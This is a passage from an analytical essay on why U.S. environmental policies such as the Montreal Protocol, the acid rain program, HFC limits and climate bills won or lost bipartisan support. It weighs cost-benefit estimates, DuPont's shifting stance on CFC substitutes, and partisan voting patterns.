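In 1990 nobody could have shown Congress that the benefits would exceed the costs by this much. Some studies predicted that they would be about equal. Portney (1990) wrote in *Policy Watch* that the costs and benefits of the likely changes to the Clean Air Act were "more often, not known". According to Schmalensee and Stavins, no credible estimates existed of the benefits of different SO2 targets. Officials instead chose a target near the "elbow" of the cost curve, the point beyond which each additional ton becomes much more expensive to remove.

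The cost forecasts were high. The utilities' trade association predicted that the amendments would cost its industry up to $4.5 billion a year, and the Business Roundtable, which represents the heads of large companies, predicted a total cost to the economy of $104 billion a year, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Our impact* (2010). The fund, which campaigned for the law, collected these forecasts to show how wrong they were. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank opposed to the bills, also published an article that put the cost of cutting SO2 at tens of billions of dollars. Utilities expected a permit to emit one ton of SO2 to cost $1,000 to $1,500, and EPA expected $750. The price stayed below $250 until 2003, partly because railroad deregulation had made it cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal from the West.

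The 1990 vote is therefore hard to explain with any theory that requires expected benefits to far exceed costs. Large majorities of both parties in Congress approved the program when economists thought its benefits might barely cover its costs and businesses were warning that those costs would be very high. Members may have distrusted the warnings, since industries often exaggerate the cost of regulation. They may also have valued lakes and forests more than economists did, or wanted the health benefits of the bill's other titles. These explanations are plausible, but they all rely on something other than the estimates.

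The estimates are more useful for explaining who opposed the program. Coal miners and electricity customers in the Midwest would bear much of the cost, while many of the benefits would go to people downwind. That fits the regional pattern among the Democrats who voted no. National totals don't show this kind of conflict, because a policy can benefit the country overall and still leave West Virginia worse off.

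### Whether officials acted on the estimates

Three responses to Sunstein question different steps of his argument. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, Grundmann (2012) denies that cost-benefit analysis played a decisive role in the ozone treaty. Grundmann, who studies the relationship between science and policy, credits a coalition of atmospheric scientists and officials at EPA, NASA, the State Department and other agencies, which prevailed despite long resistance from Reagan and the White House. He adds that other circumstances helped, such as American CFC makers' wish to have their European competitors regulated too.

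Documents from the time show that the administration was at least discussing costs and benefits. *Statement of Eileen Claussen* (Claussen, 1987), EPA's prepared testimony for a Senate hearing in May 1987, covered the agency's preliminary analysis of both. A week after the hearing, the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a paper for Reagan's cabinet-level advisers, described the goal as a policy "in which the benefits outweigh the costs" and called the potential costs of inaction enormous.

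A memo dated May 15, 1987, released by the research group National Security Archive (1987), estimates that freezing CFCs and then cutting them by 20 percent would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. A further cut of 30 percent would prevent another 78,700 deaths, a benefit worth $106 billion. Industry estimated that a freeze would cost the country about $1 billion. The memo concludes that the benefits were much larger than either industry's or EPA's estimates of the costs of control.

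Grundmann relies heavily on the account of Richard Benedick, who took part in the negotiations. But Sunstein quotes a passage from the same account in which Benedick calls a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers "a major break" in the administration's internal dispute. EPA already wanted strong controls, and the White House budget office was skeptical. The study probably made it harder for skeptics in a Republican administration to reject controls, because it applied a standard they accepted, though it did not create the coalition that Grundmann describes.

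The final estimates also came too late to influence the Senate's vote. The Senate approved the treaty in March 1988, and EPA did not issue its final *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) until that August. Senators could have known the preliminary estimates, but when they voted, the treaty also had the support of a Republican president and the main CFC manufacturer. Either might have been enough to persuade a senator who had never seen an estimate.

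Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, makes a similar objection about the Kyoto Protocol. He worked in the government from 1992 to 2001 and says that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong role in its climate policy. Instead, agencies with different missions bargained over each position. He considers the analyses nearly worthless because nobody could put a price on a change in ocean currents or know whether Kyoto would lead to stricter treaties. He recalls hearing that when a member of his staff asked George W. Bush why he would not sign the protocol, Bush replied that "it wouldn't be cool".

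Magraw offers other reasons for the American position. Congress was hostile to regulation from 1997 to 2006. The Bush administration had close ties to the oil industry and disliked international agreements, and the Senate was unwilling to approve environmental treaties in general. Politics had also been bitterly partisan almost continuously since 1997.

Several of Magraw's reasons apply only after Bush took office in 2001, so they cannot account for the Senate's 95–0 vote in 1997. Bitter partisanship cannot explain why no Democrat voted against the resolution either. The resolution's two conditions, on economic harm and on developing countries, are close to the rough judgment that Sunstein attributes to the senators. Magraw's list is more helpful for explaining the later period, when a Republican administration turned away from climate policy altogether and many Democrats did not.

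Orszag and Dinan, in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, accept that perceived costs and benefits matter but question how Sunstein measures them. Orszag was then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and Dinan was its senior adviser on climate. They note that Nordhaus and Boyer converted the chance of a catastrophe, defined as losing a quarter of the world's income, into a smaller, certain loss. A 2 percent chance of losing 25 percent, for example, becomes a certain loss of 0.5 percent. Many people would pay more than that to avoid the risk, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. Orszag and Dinan suggest treating emission cuts as insurance, which would make them worth more to the United States.

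They also find a problem with Sunstein's suggestion to bring China into a global trading system by giving it generous permits. For a given global limit, this would leave fewer permits for the United States, which would have to buy more of them. Benefits would rise relative to costs for China and fall for the United States, so by Sunstein's own reasoning the United States would be even less likely to join.

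Sunstein has a good answer to the point about catastrophe, because he is explaining what officials believed, not what they should have believed. But this makes his theory harder to test. If the theory depends on the costs and benefits senators perceived, and the main evidence of those perceptions is their votes, it could fit almost any vote. Testing it requires independent evidence of their beliefs, such as the memos of 1987. No comparable evidence shows what individual Republicans and Democrats expected climate legislation to cost.

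### Unpopular policies and partisan ones

Even if Sunstein is right about both treaties, he explains only why one was popular and the other wasn't. His argument doesn't explain partisan division, since the Senate was unanimous both times.

A policy's cost can divide the parties if they differ in how much they will accept. Suppose nearly all Democrats would accept a climate bill that cost households up to $500 a year, and nearly all Republicans one that cost up to $100. Both parties would support a bill that cost $20 and oppose one that cost $2,000, so only a bill that cost between $100 and $500 would divide them. On this account, the Montreal Protocol was cheap enough for both parties, the Kyoto Protocol was too expensive for both, and the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 fell between their limits.

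Estimated costs don't explain well why House Republicans supported the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments but opposed the Waxman-Markey climate bill in 2009. The Business Roundtable's forecast for the 1990 amendments works out to about $1,100 per household, and 87 percent of House Republicans voted for them on first passage. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2009 that Waxman-Markey would cost about $175 per household in 2020, and 4 percent of House Republicans voted for it. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the Business Roundtable had reason to exaggerate and opponents of Waxman-Markey had much higher estimates of their own. Still, if cost alone drove the change, the cost Republicans would accept must have fallen a great deal between 1990 and 2009, and that fall would need its own explanation.

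The parties could also divide over a policy if the people who would pay for it live mostly in places that one party represents. The coal states that fought the acid rain program had many Democrats in Congress, so the conflict cut across party lines. If such places later elected more Republicans, the same costs would divide Congress more closely along party lines. This probably accounts for part of the split over climate change. But in 2009 only one of California's 19 House Republicans voted for Waxman-Markey, although the state generated very little of its electricity from coal. If local costs had mattered most, more of them should have supported the bill.

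People may also see costs differently because of their party. The social cost of carbon, an official estimate of the harm in dollars from one additional ton of CO2, shows how this can happen. Under Obama, the government's main estimate was roughly $50. The first Trump administration lowered it to between $1 and $7, mostly by counting only damage within the United States and using higher discount rates. In 2023, under Biden, EPA raised it to $190. Research advanced over those years, but much of the change came from choices about whose losses to count and how to value the future. The estimated benefit of cutting emissions is therefore partly a result of the partisan conflict and can't fully explain it.

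### Cheaper clean energy and the partisan gap

If high costs kept Republicans from supporting climate policy, their support should have grown as clean energy got cheaper. The investment bank Lazard estimated in 2025 that electricity from a new large solar farm cost $38 to $78 per megawatt-hour without subsidies, compared with $48 to $109 from an efficient new gas plant and $71 to $173 from a new coal plant. These figures leave out some of the cost of backup power for when the sun isn't shining, but they show that for many new power plants, the lower-emission choice is now also the cheaper one.

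The benefits of cutting emissions remain much less certain. In 2024 researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated in *Nature* that climate change would reduce world income by 19 percent within about 25 years. They retracted the paper in December 2025, after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had skewed the results. That year the second Trump administration also told federal agencies to stop using the social cost of carbon wherever the law allowed. Officials therefore have better figures for the costs than they had in 1997, but still no agreed figure for the benefits.

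Cheaper technology has not produced bipartisan support in the most important votes. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 relied mainly on tax credits for clean energy and put no general price or cap on CO2, so it avoided the higher energy bills that opponents had warned of in 2009. No Republican in either chamber voted for it. The 2025 budget law, which passed without Democratic votes, ended many of the act's wind and solar credits early. Both laws covered much else, so neither vote cleanly measures opinion on climate policy. But if cost had been the main obstacle, at least a few Republicans should have been willing to support a separate climate bill subsidizing clean energy, and no such coalition formed around wind and solar power.

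Nuclear power, like solar power, is low in carbon, but new nuclear plants are among the most expensive sources of electricity. In 2024 the Senate voted 88–2 for a bill that included measures to speed up the licensing of new reactors. Those measures cost the government little, and senators could support them for reasons unrelated to the climate, such as competition with Russia and China. Even so, if bipartisan support depended on the cost of abatement, solar power would have more of it in Congress than nuclear power does, but it has less.

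Cost may still help explain why climate change polarized. Power plants produce less than a third of the country's energy-related CO2, and cheap solar panels do little to cut emissions from steelmaking or air travel. Cheaper clean power also helps people who buy electricity but hurts those who mine coal or sell gas, so the strongest opponents of climate policy may have more to lose than before. Cost also clearly affects what companies build. Texas generates more wind power than any other state, even though its leaders are mostly Republican and often hostile to federal climate policy.

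## Chemical makers and their substitutes, from CFCs to HFCs

Companies usually respond to costs sooner than legislators do, so their conduct may explain some of the politics. DuPont, the world's largest CFC manufacturer, called for limits before its substitutes were ready, and the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol before the company agreed to stop making CFCs. This history only partly supports a popular account of the treaty, in which DuPont opposed regulation until it had something more profitable to sell, then changed sides and left politicians of both parties with little to disagree about. In that account, oil and coal companies kept opposing regulation because they never had such a product.

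### From denial to phase-out

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont's position changed. In the mid-1970s the company had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. After Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974, DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years while scientists resolved the uncertainties. It warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people.

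DuPont also made a promise that it later had trouble getting out of. In June 1975 it advertised in the New York Times that it would stop making the chemicals if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. *Du Pont*, a paper by critics of the company, reports that about two weeks later a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale". That quotation is second-hand, and it doesn't fit well with Maxwell and Briscoe's description of the chairman, Irving Shapiro, as a lawyer who thought that fighting environmental laws in public usually backfired.

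Consumers and their suppliers began turning away from CFC sprays before the science was settled. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other large companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Almost every American company had switched before the federal ban of 1978, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by people who worked on ozone policy. Most European governments allowed CFC sprays, so Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling to that market. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other American producers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. The ban also left them with idle factories, and CFC prices, adjusted for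 inflation, did not rise for more than a decade.

DuPont looked for CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. Estimates of its spending vary, and Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* gives a high one of about $70 million. In 1980 EPA proposed to regulate the remaining uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped organize a group of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The pressure to regulate soon faded, as the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent and the Reagan administration had little interest in new regulation. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

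The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived concern about CFCs. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran atmospheric models that assumed growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the head of the Alliance concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first.

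In September 1986 the Alliance accepted the need for international limits. DuPont then announced that it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions of CFCs" and supported a treaty under the United Nations, though it still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger. DuPont had roughly a freeze in mind, and producers objected loudly when American negotiators asked for far more. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, while EPA wanted it done in ten. DuPont eventually supported the treaty's 50 percent cut as preferable to a stricter American law.

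DuPont's final change of position on CFCs took less than three weeks. On March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators who had asked the company to stop making CFCs that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On March 15, the Ozone Trends Panel, a large scientific review led by NASA, reported that ozone had already declined by 1.7 to 3 percent over the Northern Hemisphere and by up to 6 percent in winter. On March 24, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production entirely.

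The Senate approved the treaty 83–0 on March 14, one day before the panel's report and ten days before DuPont's announcement. Senators knew that DuPont accepted the treaty, but they did not yet know that it would give up CFCs. Producers were still objecting to large cuts in June 1987, when the Senate voted 80–2 for a resolution seeking a strong treaty. The resolution imposed no requirements on anyone, so it is limited evidence, but it suggests that most senators of both parties were willing to ask for more than the industry wanted.

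### Why DuPont preferred a treaty

CFCs brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, according to Falkner, and earned below-average profit margins. In the early 1980s, the after-tax operating profit on them was about 3 percent of sales. DuPont could therefore lose its whole CFC business without the serious damage a coal company would suffer from losing coal.

The substitutes were likely to have higher profit margins than CFCs. CFCs were commodity chemicals that many companies could make, and DuPont gave its largest customers big discounts. The likely replacements required difficult chemical engineering and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few large companies could compete. Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected to sell the substitutes at 5 to 10 times the price of the two most common CFCs. According to Andersen and colleagues, a team of experts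 working with EPA estimated in 1987, when CFCs sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, that the substitutes would cost only 3 to 5 times as much to produce.

Customers could afford such an increase because most products contain very little of the chemical. If a refrigerator holds half a kilogram of coolant, the coolant costs less than a dollar at CFC prices. At 3 to 10 times those prices, it costs about $2 to $9, still a small part of the refrigerator's price. But no refrigerator company would voluntarily pay even that much while its competitors could still buy CFCs, so selling the substitutes required a law that took CFCs off the market.

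American producers would have lost sales under a law covering only the United States, as they had in 1978, while European producers would not. A treaty would restrict everyone and create a world market for the replacements. Negotiators had also compromised on a treaty weaker than the rules the United States would probably have adopted without one. DuPont's support depended on assurances that the treaty would give European producers no competitive advantage.

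Selling substitutes at higher prices was a gamble for DuPont, because it could not know how large the market would be. At five times the old price, a company must keep a fifth of its old volume to match its old revenue. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15 percent of the uses that once relied on ozone-depleting chemicals switched to HFCs and similar compounds. If volumes followed the same pattern, revenue would fall by a quarter at five times the old price and rise by half at ten times. This is a rough calculation for the whole industry, and it measures revenue, not profit.

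### Which came first, the rules or the substitutes

Sunstein writes that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives when the treaty was negotiated. Ted Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, disagrees in a reply printed in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). He says that chemists could name a couple of dozen plausible replacements as soon as CFCs came under suspicion, and that within a few years several companies confirmed they could make them. But DuPont reported in 1979 that every candidate had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and would need ten years of research. Companies then stopped working on them. The advances that made substitutes practical began in early 1988, after governments agreed to the 50 percent cut.

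Parson may make DuPont sound a little too pessimistic. He says that in mid-1986 the company only repeated its 1979 findings, and that environmental advocates and EPA officials persuaded people to interpret them more optimistically. A few months later, DuPont still had no finished product, but it gave the government a written estimate that it could introduce alternatives in volume in "roughly five years" if it had the necessary incentives. That time would cover toxicity tests, new factories and changes to equipment.

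The economist Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the question with numbers. She made a list of 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and counted how many American patents and scientific articles mentioned them each year. For comparison, she counted mentions of other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Her main estimate is a difference in differences:

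effect = (S₁ − S₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Here S is the yearly patent count for CFC substitutes, C is the count for the comparison chemicals, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the treaty. Suppose patents on substitutes rose from 10 to 55 a year, while patents on the comparison chemicals rose from 10 to 15. The effect would be 45 − 5 = 40 patents a year, or 400 percent of the original level. Subtracting the increase for the comparison chemicals removes the influence of anything that raised patenting on industrial chemicals in general.

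Dugoua estimates an increase of about 400 percent for patents and 500 percent for articles. A second method, which compares the substitutes with a weighted mix of other chemicals chosen to match their history before 1987, gives smaller estimates of about 135 and 180 percent. Both counts were low and flat before the treaty. The increases become statistically significant in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles, a delay that roughly matches the time it takes to turn new research into publications.

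She also looked for evidence of the secret breakthrough that some people suspected DuPont of hiding. A company with a finished invention would have had good reason to patent it as soon as the treaty created a market, because its competitors were working on the same chemicals. Patenting would then have jumped right after the signing, but it rose gradually.

The study is good evidence that most of the inventive work followed the treaty, but not that the treaty caused all of it. The Trends Panel report and DuPont's announcement came only six months after the signing and affected CFC substitutes but not the comparison chemicals, so the estimate of the treaty's effect includes theirs. Dugoua also tests whether consumer pressure explains the increase by looking at molecules that consumer appliances did not use. Patents on those rose by a similar amount, so consumer pressure is unlikely to have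 been the main cause.

Much of the disagreement disappears when each use of CFCs is considered separately, as in this table based on Falkner, Dugoua, and Andersen and colleagues.

| Use | Situation when governments signed the treaty | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Americans already used hydrocarbons, pumps and roll-ons | European companies switched to hydrocarbons within a few years |
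| Fast-food packaging | A less harmful chemical, HCFC-22, was in production for other uses | The Food and Drug Administration approved it for packaging in 1988 |
| Refrigerators and air conditioners | Companies knew of candidate chemicals but had not finished testing them | Companies used HCFC-22 first and later an HFC |
| Cleaning electronics | Producers expected a replacement to be very hard to find | Electronics companies adopted new cleaners or stopped needing to clean the parts |

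HCFCs are close relatives of CFCs that destroy much less ozone. In refrigeration, forecasts for when substitutes would be ready changed quickly after the treaty. In 1988 producers did not expect to make the most promising HFC on a commercial scale before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990. DuPont's spending on substitutes also grew, from more than $30 million in 1988 to more than $45 million in 1989, according to Falkner.

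Companies had substitutes for sprays before the 1978 ban and knew before 1987 of chemicals that might work in refrigerators, but they developed those chemicals only under the threat of regulation. This weakens the claim that ozone protection was bipartisan because the problem had already been solved. It still fits a weaker claim, that legislators of both parties were willing to support a modest first step when the main producer said it could probably comply. Halving CFC use was a large cut, but companies had more than ten years to make it, and they could achieve part of it cheaply through recycling and more careful use.

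The treaty also made later agreements easier. As substitutes improved, governments agreed in 1990 to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Economists' models often predict that countries will sign environmental treaties only if compliance is cheap. Dugoua suggests that they may also sign if they expect compliance to become cheap, and that a binding first step can help lower the cost.

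### Profit, science and the limits of DuPont's power

Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont acted mainly out of commercial interest, although they also give weight to the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. Parson thinks the company was reacting to scientific assessments and to rules it expected, and he says it made its March 1988 decision "in panic". DuPont's own explanation is close to Parson's but more flattering. McFarland (2007) told a House committee in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* that the phase-out was voluntary and that the company based it on the scientific consensus. He was one of the two scientists who had recommended the phase-out, and he still worked for DuPont when he testified.

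The commercial explanation does not fit DuPont's behavior in the early 1980s well. CFCs were already only marginally profitable and DuPont knew of possible substitutes, yet it lobbied against the rules that would have created a market for them. It began supporting limits only when regulation looked likely. Its resistance to large cuts in 1987 and Heckert's letter of March 1988 are also hard to explain if it was eager to start selling replacements. DuPont may have wanted a slow transition that let it use up its old factories, in which case it was trying to limit its losses as much as to profit from substitutes.

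Science also does not fully explain DuPont's change of position. The company still considered the science very uncertain in 1986, so new certainty cannot be the reason. DuPont accepted evidence against CFCs, which it was phasing out, sooner than it accepted limits on HCFCs, in which it had just invested. HCFCs also damage the ozone layer, though less, and DuPont planned to use them to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand for CFCs. When environmental groups proposed to ban many HCFCs, DuPont warned Congress against relying on other technologies and said that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment.

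ICI had scientific knowledge similar to DuPont's and had studied many of the same possible substitutes in the 1970s, yet it opposed strong limits during the treaty negotiations. Andersen and colleagues call it obstructionist even after the treaty was signed. Knowledge of substitutes therefore cannot explain why DuPont moved first. The obvious difference is that DuPont had already lost its American spray-can business and expected more regulation at home, while ICI still sold CFCs for sprays and had a sympathetic government.

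ICI's managers suspected that DuPont had a secret breakthrough and wanted the treaty to hurt its European rivals. According to Parson, this story entered the academic literature through a 1993 paper whose researchers interviewed ICI executives and believed them. Maxwell apparently wrote that paper with someone other than Briscoe. Maxwell and Briscoe's 1997 article describes the breakthrough only as something that European producers feared. Another common story, that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were expiring, is even weaker, because the original patents had expired decades earlier.

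Once the treaty was in force, ICI adapted quickly. It invested more decisively in HFCs than DuPont did and told the British government that an early switch was feasible. DuPont and Atochem put more money into HCFCs. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted an earlier end to HCFCs, while the United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, defended them. In Falkner's account, the negotiating positions followed the companies' investments.

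Falkner also shows that producers had little control over their customers. European spray-can manufacturers turned to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs. The electronics industry had insisted that it could not do without the solvent CFC-113, but in 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small firm named Petroferm announced a cleaner made from a natural product. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* described a "very hot race" for substitutes in which small firms like Petroferm competed with the chemical giants. Producers did better in refrigeration, where manufacturers had long relied on them for technical advice.

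Congress did not simply follow DuPont either. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, it taxed the extra profits that producers could make as CFCs became scarce, and the 1990 amendments included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute in production. Large majorities of both parties voted for the amendments. If Republicans had supported ozone protection only because DuPont wanted it, we would expect more of them to have objected to these measures.

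No case study can prove why DuPont acted as it did. Maxwell and Briscoe thank DuPont officials for their help, and people who took part in a decision that later won praise have reason to remember it as principled. A DuPont executive testified that nobody mentioned the financial effects during the week of the phase-out decision, which may be true, but managers had studied those effects two years earlier. The company's critics have the opposite bias. *Du Pont* quotes the head of the company's CFC division as seeing "a tremendous market potential" once regulators were about to eliminate most existing sales, but the quote doesn't show that DuPont promoted the rule to create that market.

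By 1988 science, profit and the expected rules all favored the same decision, so only cases where they conflicted can show which one moved DuPont. When the science seemed reassuring in the early 1980s, DuPont didn't pursue the profits from substitutes, and when evidence against HCFCs threatened its investments in 1990, it resisted. On this record, DuPont supported limits when regulation was a credible threat and it had a good chance of selling the replacement. For explaining votes in Congress, this pattern matters more than what its managers privately believed.

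### HFCs after the parties split

HFCs are a rare later test of the substitute explanation. These greenhouse gases do not deplete the ozone layer, so limiting them is almost purely a climate policy. Congress should have divided over HFCs as it did over CO2 if party sorting or hostility to climate policy had made cooperation impossible, whereas some Republicans should have supported limits if substitutes matter.

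The companies again had a new product to sell, and regulation, this time foreign, had again created a market for it. The European Union had decided to phase out the HFC used in car air conditioners in new models from 2011. McFarland told the House committee in 2007 that DuPont had found a replacement with about 3 percent of that HFC's warming effect. McFarland then asked for an American cap on the HFCs that warm the climate most. DuPont later put its fluorochemicals business into a separate company, Chemours.

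Producers without a replacement opposed limits on HFCs. In 2015 EPA issued a rule that would have ended many uses of HFCs. Two HFC makers, Mexichem and Arkema, challenged it, while Chemours and Honeywell, which sold newer alternatives, defended it. A federal appeals court struck down much of the rule in 2017, ruling that EPA could not use an ozone law to make companies replace chemicals that do not deplete ozone. After the ruling, any broad limit on HFCs would need a new law.

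In December 2020, Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which requires companies to cut the production and consumption of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Its main sponsors in the Senate were John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat. Honeywell makes an HFC replacement in Louisiana, and Chemours has its headquarters in Delaware. Supporters could present the bill as help for American manufacturers. To win over other Republicans, the sponsors agreed to restrict the states' power to regulate some uses of HFCs for at least five years.

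Congress passed the AIM Act as part of an enormous bill that funded the government and provided pandemic relief. The Senate approved the bill 92–6, and Donald Trump signed it. Because the bill covered so much else, the vote doesn't reveal the parties' views of HFCs. But leaders of both parties had to agree to include the act, something they had never done for a limit on CO2.

The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol commits countries to reduce HFCs. Donald Trump did not send it to the Senate in his first term, but Joe Biden did, and the Senate approved it 69–27 in September 2022. All 48 Democratic caucus members who voted supported it, as did 21 of the 48 Republicans who voted. Senators had first attached a declaration that China should not count as a developing country under the treaty, which addressed one of the main objections to the Kyoto Protocol.

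| Measure | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, Senate, 1988 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Waxman-Markey climate bill, House, 2009 | 4% | 83% | 79 points |
| Kigali Amendment, Senate, 2022 | 44% | 100% | 56 points |

Republican support for Kigali was 44 percent, compared with 4 percent for Waxman-Markey, even though the parties had moved further apart by 2022. General polarization therefore can't fully explain the division over climate legislation. The gap also gives a rough idea of how much favorable conditions can achieve, in this case substitutes, low costs, organized support from manufacturers and an existing treaty that had worked. HFCs also account for only a few percent of American greenhouse gas emissions. The vote alone is not enough to determine which of these advantages mattered most, and senators may vote differently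 from House members.

Even so, more than half of the Republicans who voted opposed Kigali. In 1988 no Republican had voted against the original treaty, which covered similar products made by many of the same companies. Partisan sorting may not be the only reason Republican support fell, because the pollutant was different and some senators objected to China's longer deadlines. But if substitutes and business support were enough for the parties to agree, the gap between them should have been much smaller than 56 points.

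Trump's effort to reduce regulation has since extended to HFC rules. In 2025 EPA decided to reconsider a 2023 rule that set deadlines for different industries to stop using the most harmful HFCs. That autumn it proposed to let supermarkets install equipment with more of these refrigerants until 2032 and to let contractors install home air conditioners made before 2025. The agency said this would save money. A trade association of air-conditioner manufacturers replied that prices could rise, because more equipment would need HFCs while the supply was shrinking. Companies that had already redesigned their products had little to gain from a delay.

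EPA cannot relax the overall cap in the same way, because Congress wrote it into the AIM Act. The act limits HFCs to 60 percent of the baseline from 2024 through 2028 and to 30 percent from 2029. Congress also set the acid rain cap by statute, so EPA cannot relax that one either. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Congress had given EPA too much power to distribute the HFC allowances.

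### Why oil and coal companies had nothing similar to sell

Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would face worse conditions than ozone policy, because its costs would fall on a few industries while its benefits would be spread widely. That is true of climate policy, but the burden of the CFC phase-out also fell first on a few producers. Ozone was different because those producers could expect to sell much of what replaced CFCs.

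DuPont could use its chemists, its experience with similar compounds and its relationships with refrigerator companies to develop and sell HFCs. A coal company has no comparable advantage in wind or solar power. Its most valuable assets are mines and mining rights, which lose value when customers burn less coal. Oil companies have more money and engineering skill, but their reserves are also worth less if demand for fuel falls. The loss would affect their main business, whereas CFCs brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue.

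Replacements for fossil fuels also sell for less, relative to the old product, than HFCs did. A refrigerator company that could no longer buy CFCs had few alternatives to an expensive HFC that only a handful of companies could make. Solar electricity is the same product as coal electricity once it reaches the grid, and many companies can build solar farms. An oil company entering the business would face strong competition and could not expect to charge five times the old price.

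Capturing the CO2 from a power plant's exhaust and storing it underground comes closest to a substitute that a coal company could support, because the company's customers could keep burning coal. But the equipment is expensive, and without regulation or a subsidy most power companies have no reason to buy it. CFC substitutes had the same problem in 1980. Unlike those substitutes, however, carbon capture would not increase a coal company's sales, so the best result the company can hope for is to keep its existing business.

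Fossil-fuel companies do not all have the same interests. Natural gas emits less CO2 than coal, so gas producers can gain from limits that hurt coal companies. In 2007 DuPont helped found the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups that called for mandatory limits on greenhouse gases. The large oil companies BP and ConocoPhillips also joined. The Waxman-Markey bill followed many of the group's recommendations and included a separate cap on HFCs, but only eight House Republicans voted for it. BP and ConocoPhillips left the group in early 2010. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs had coincided with bipartisan votes in 1988, but its support for this far broader policy had little visible effect on Republicans.

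Substitutes therefore explain a good deal about whether an industry fights regulation, but less about whether the fight divides the parties. In 1976, when DuPont still opposed limits on CFCs, the Senate rejected a measure on them 28–64. The Senate had only 38 Republicans, so at least about two dozen Democrats must have voted against it. When the parties were less sorted, an industry without a ready substitute could find allies in both. By 2009 most House members who agreed with the coal and oil companies were Republicans, although 44 Democrats also voted against the climate bill.

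## How the acid rain bill was passed

Unlike DuPont, the companies that had to pay for cutting acid rain never changed sides. Coal-burning utilities in the Midwest and the mines that supplied them fought federal limits throughout the 1980s, but large majorities of both parties still voted for the limits in 1990. The acid rain program therefore won bipartisan support without a willing industry.

### The deadlock of the 1980s

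The dispute over acid rain grew out of an earlier deal about coal. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to an emission limit for new coal plants but left most old plants to the states. Utilities could meet the limit by burning low-sulfur coal. In 1977 Congress changed the law, and the rules that followed made every new coal plant remove 70 to 90 percent of the sulfur from its coal, even if the coal contained little. In practice, each new plant needed a scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from the exhaust gas.

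In *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, the economists Joskow and Schmalensee write that environmentalists got a tighter standard and high-sulfur coal mines kept their customers, because plants with scrubbers could still burn that coal. Midwestern utilities also benefited, since they needed few new plants and could keep running old ones. The losers were mostly fast-growing western states, where new plants had to have scrubbers even though their coal was already fairly low in sulfur. By 1985, units that did not meet the 1971 standard for new plants produced 83 percent of power-plant SO2.

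Sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants varied widely from state to state. In the mid-1980s, plants emitted about 1,030 pounds a year per resident in West Virginia, 426 in Ohio, 45 in New York, and less than one in California and Vermont.

Members of Congress from the Northeast and West proposed many acid rain bills in the 1980s, most of which would have cut annual emissions by 6 to 12 million tons. Each approach lost votes in some region. Charging the dirtiest plants would have raised electricity rates sharply in a few Midwestern states. A national electricity tax would have spread the cost, but westerners and northeasterners didn't want to pay for Ohio's cleanup. Requiring scrubbers on old plants would have protected miners' jobs, but it would have been expensive, and the West and Northeast opposed it too. Even if most members wanted less acid rain, there may have been no majority for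 any particular bill.

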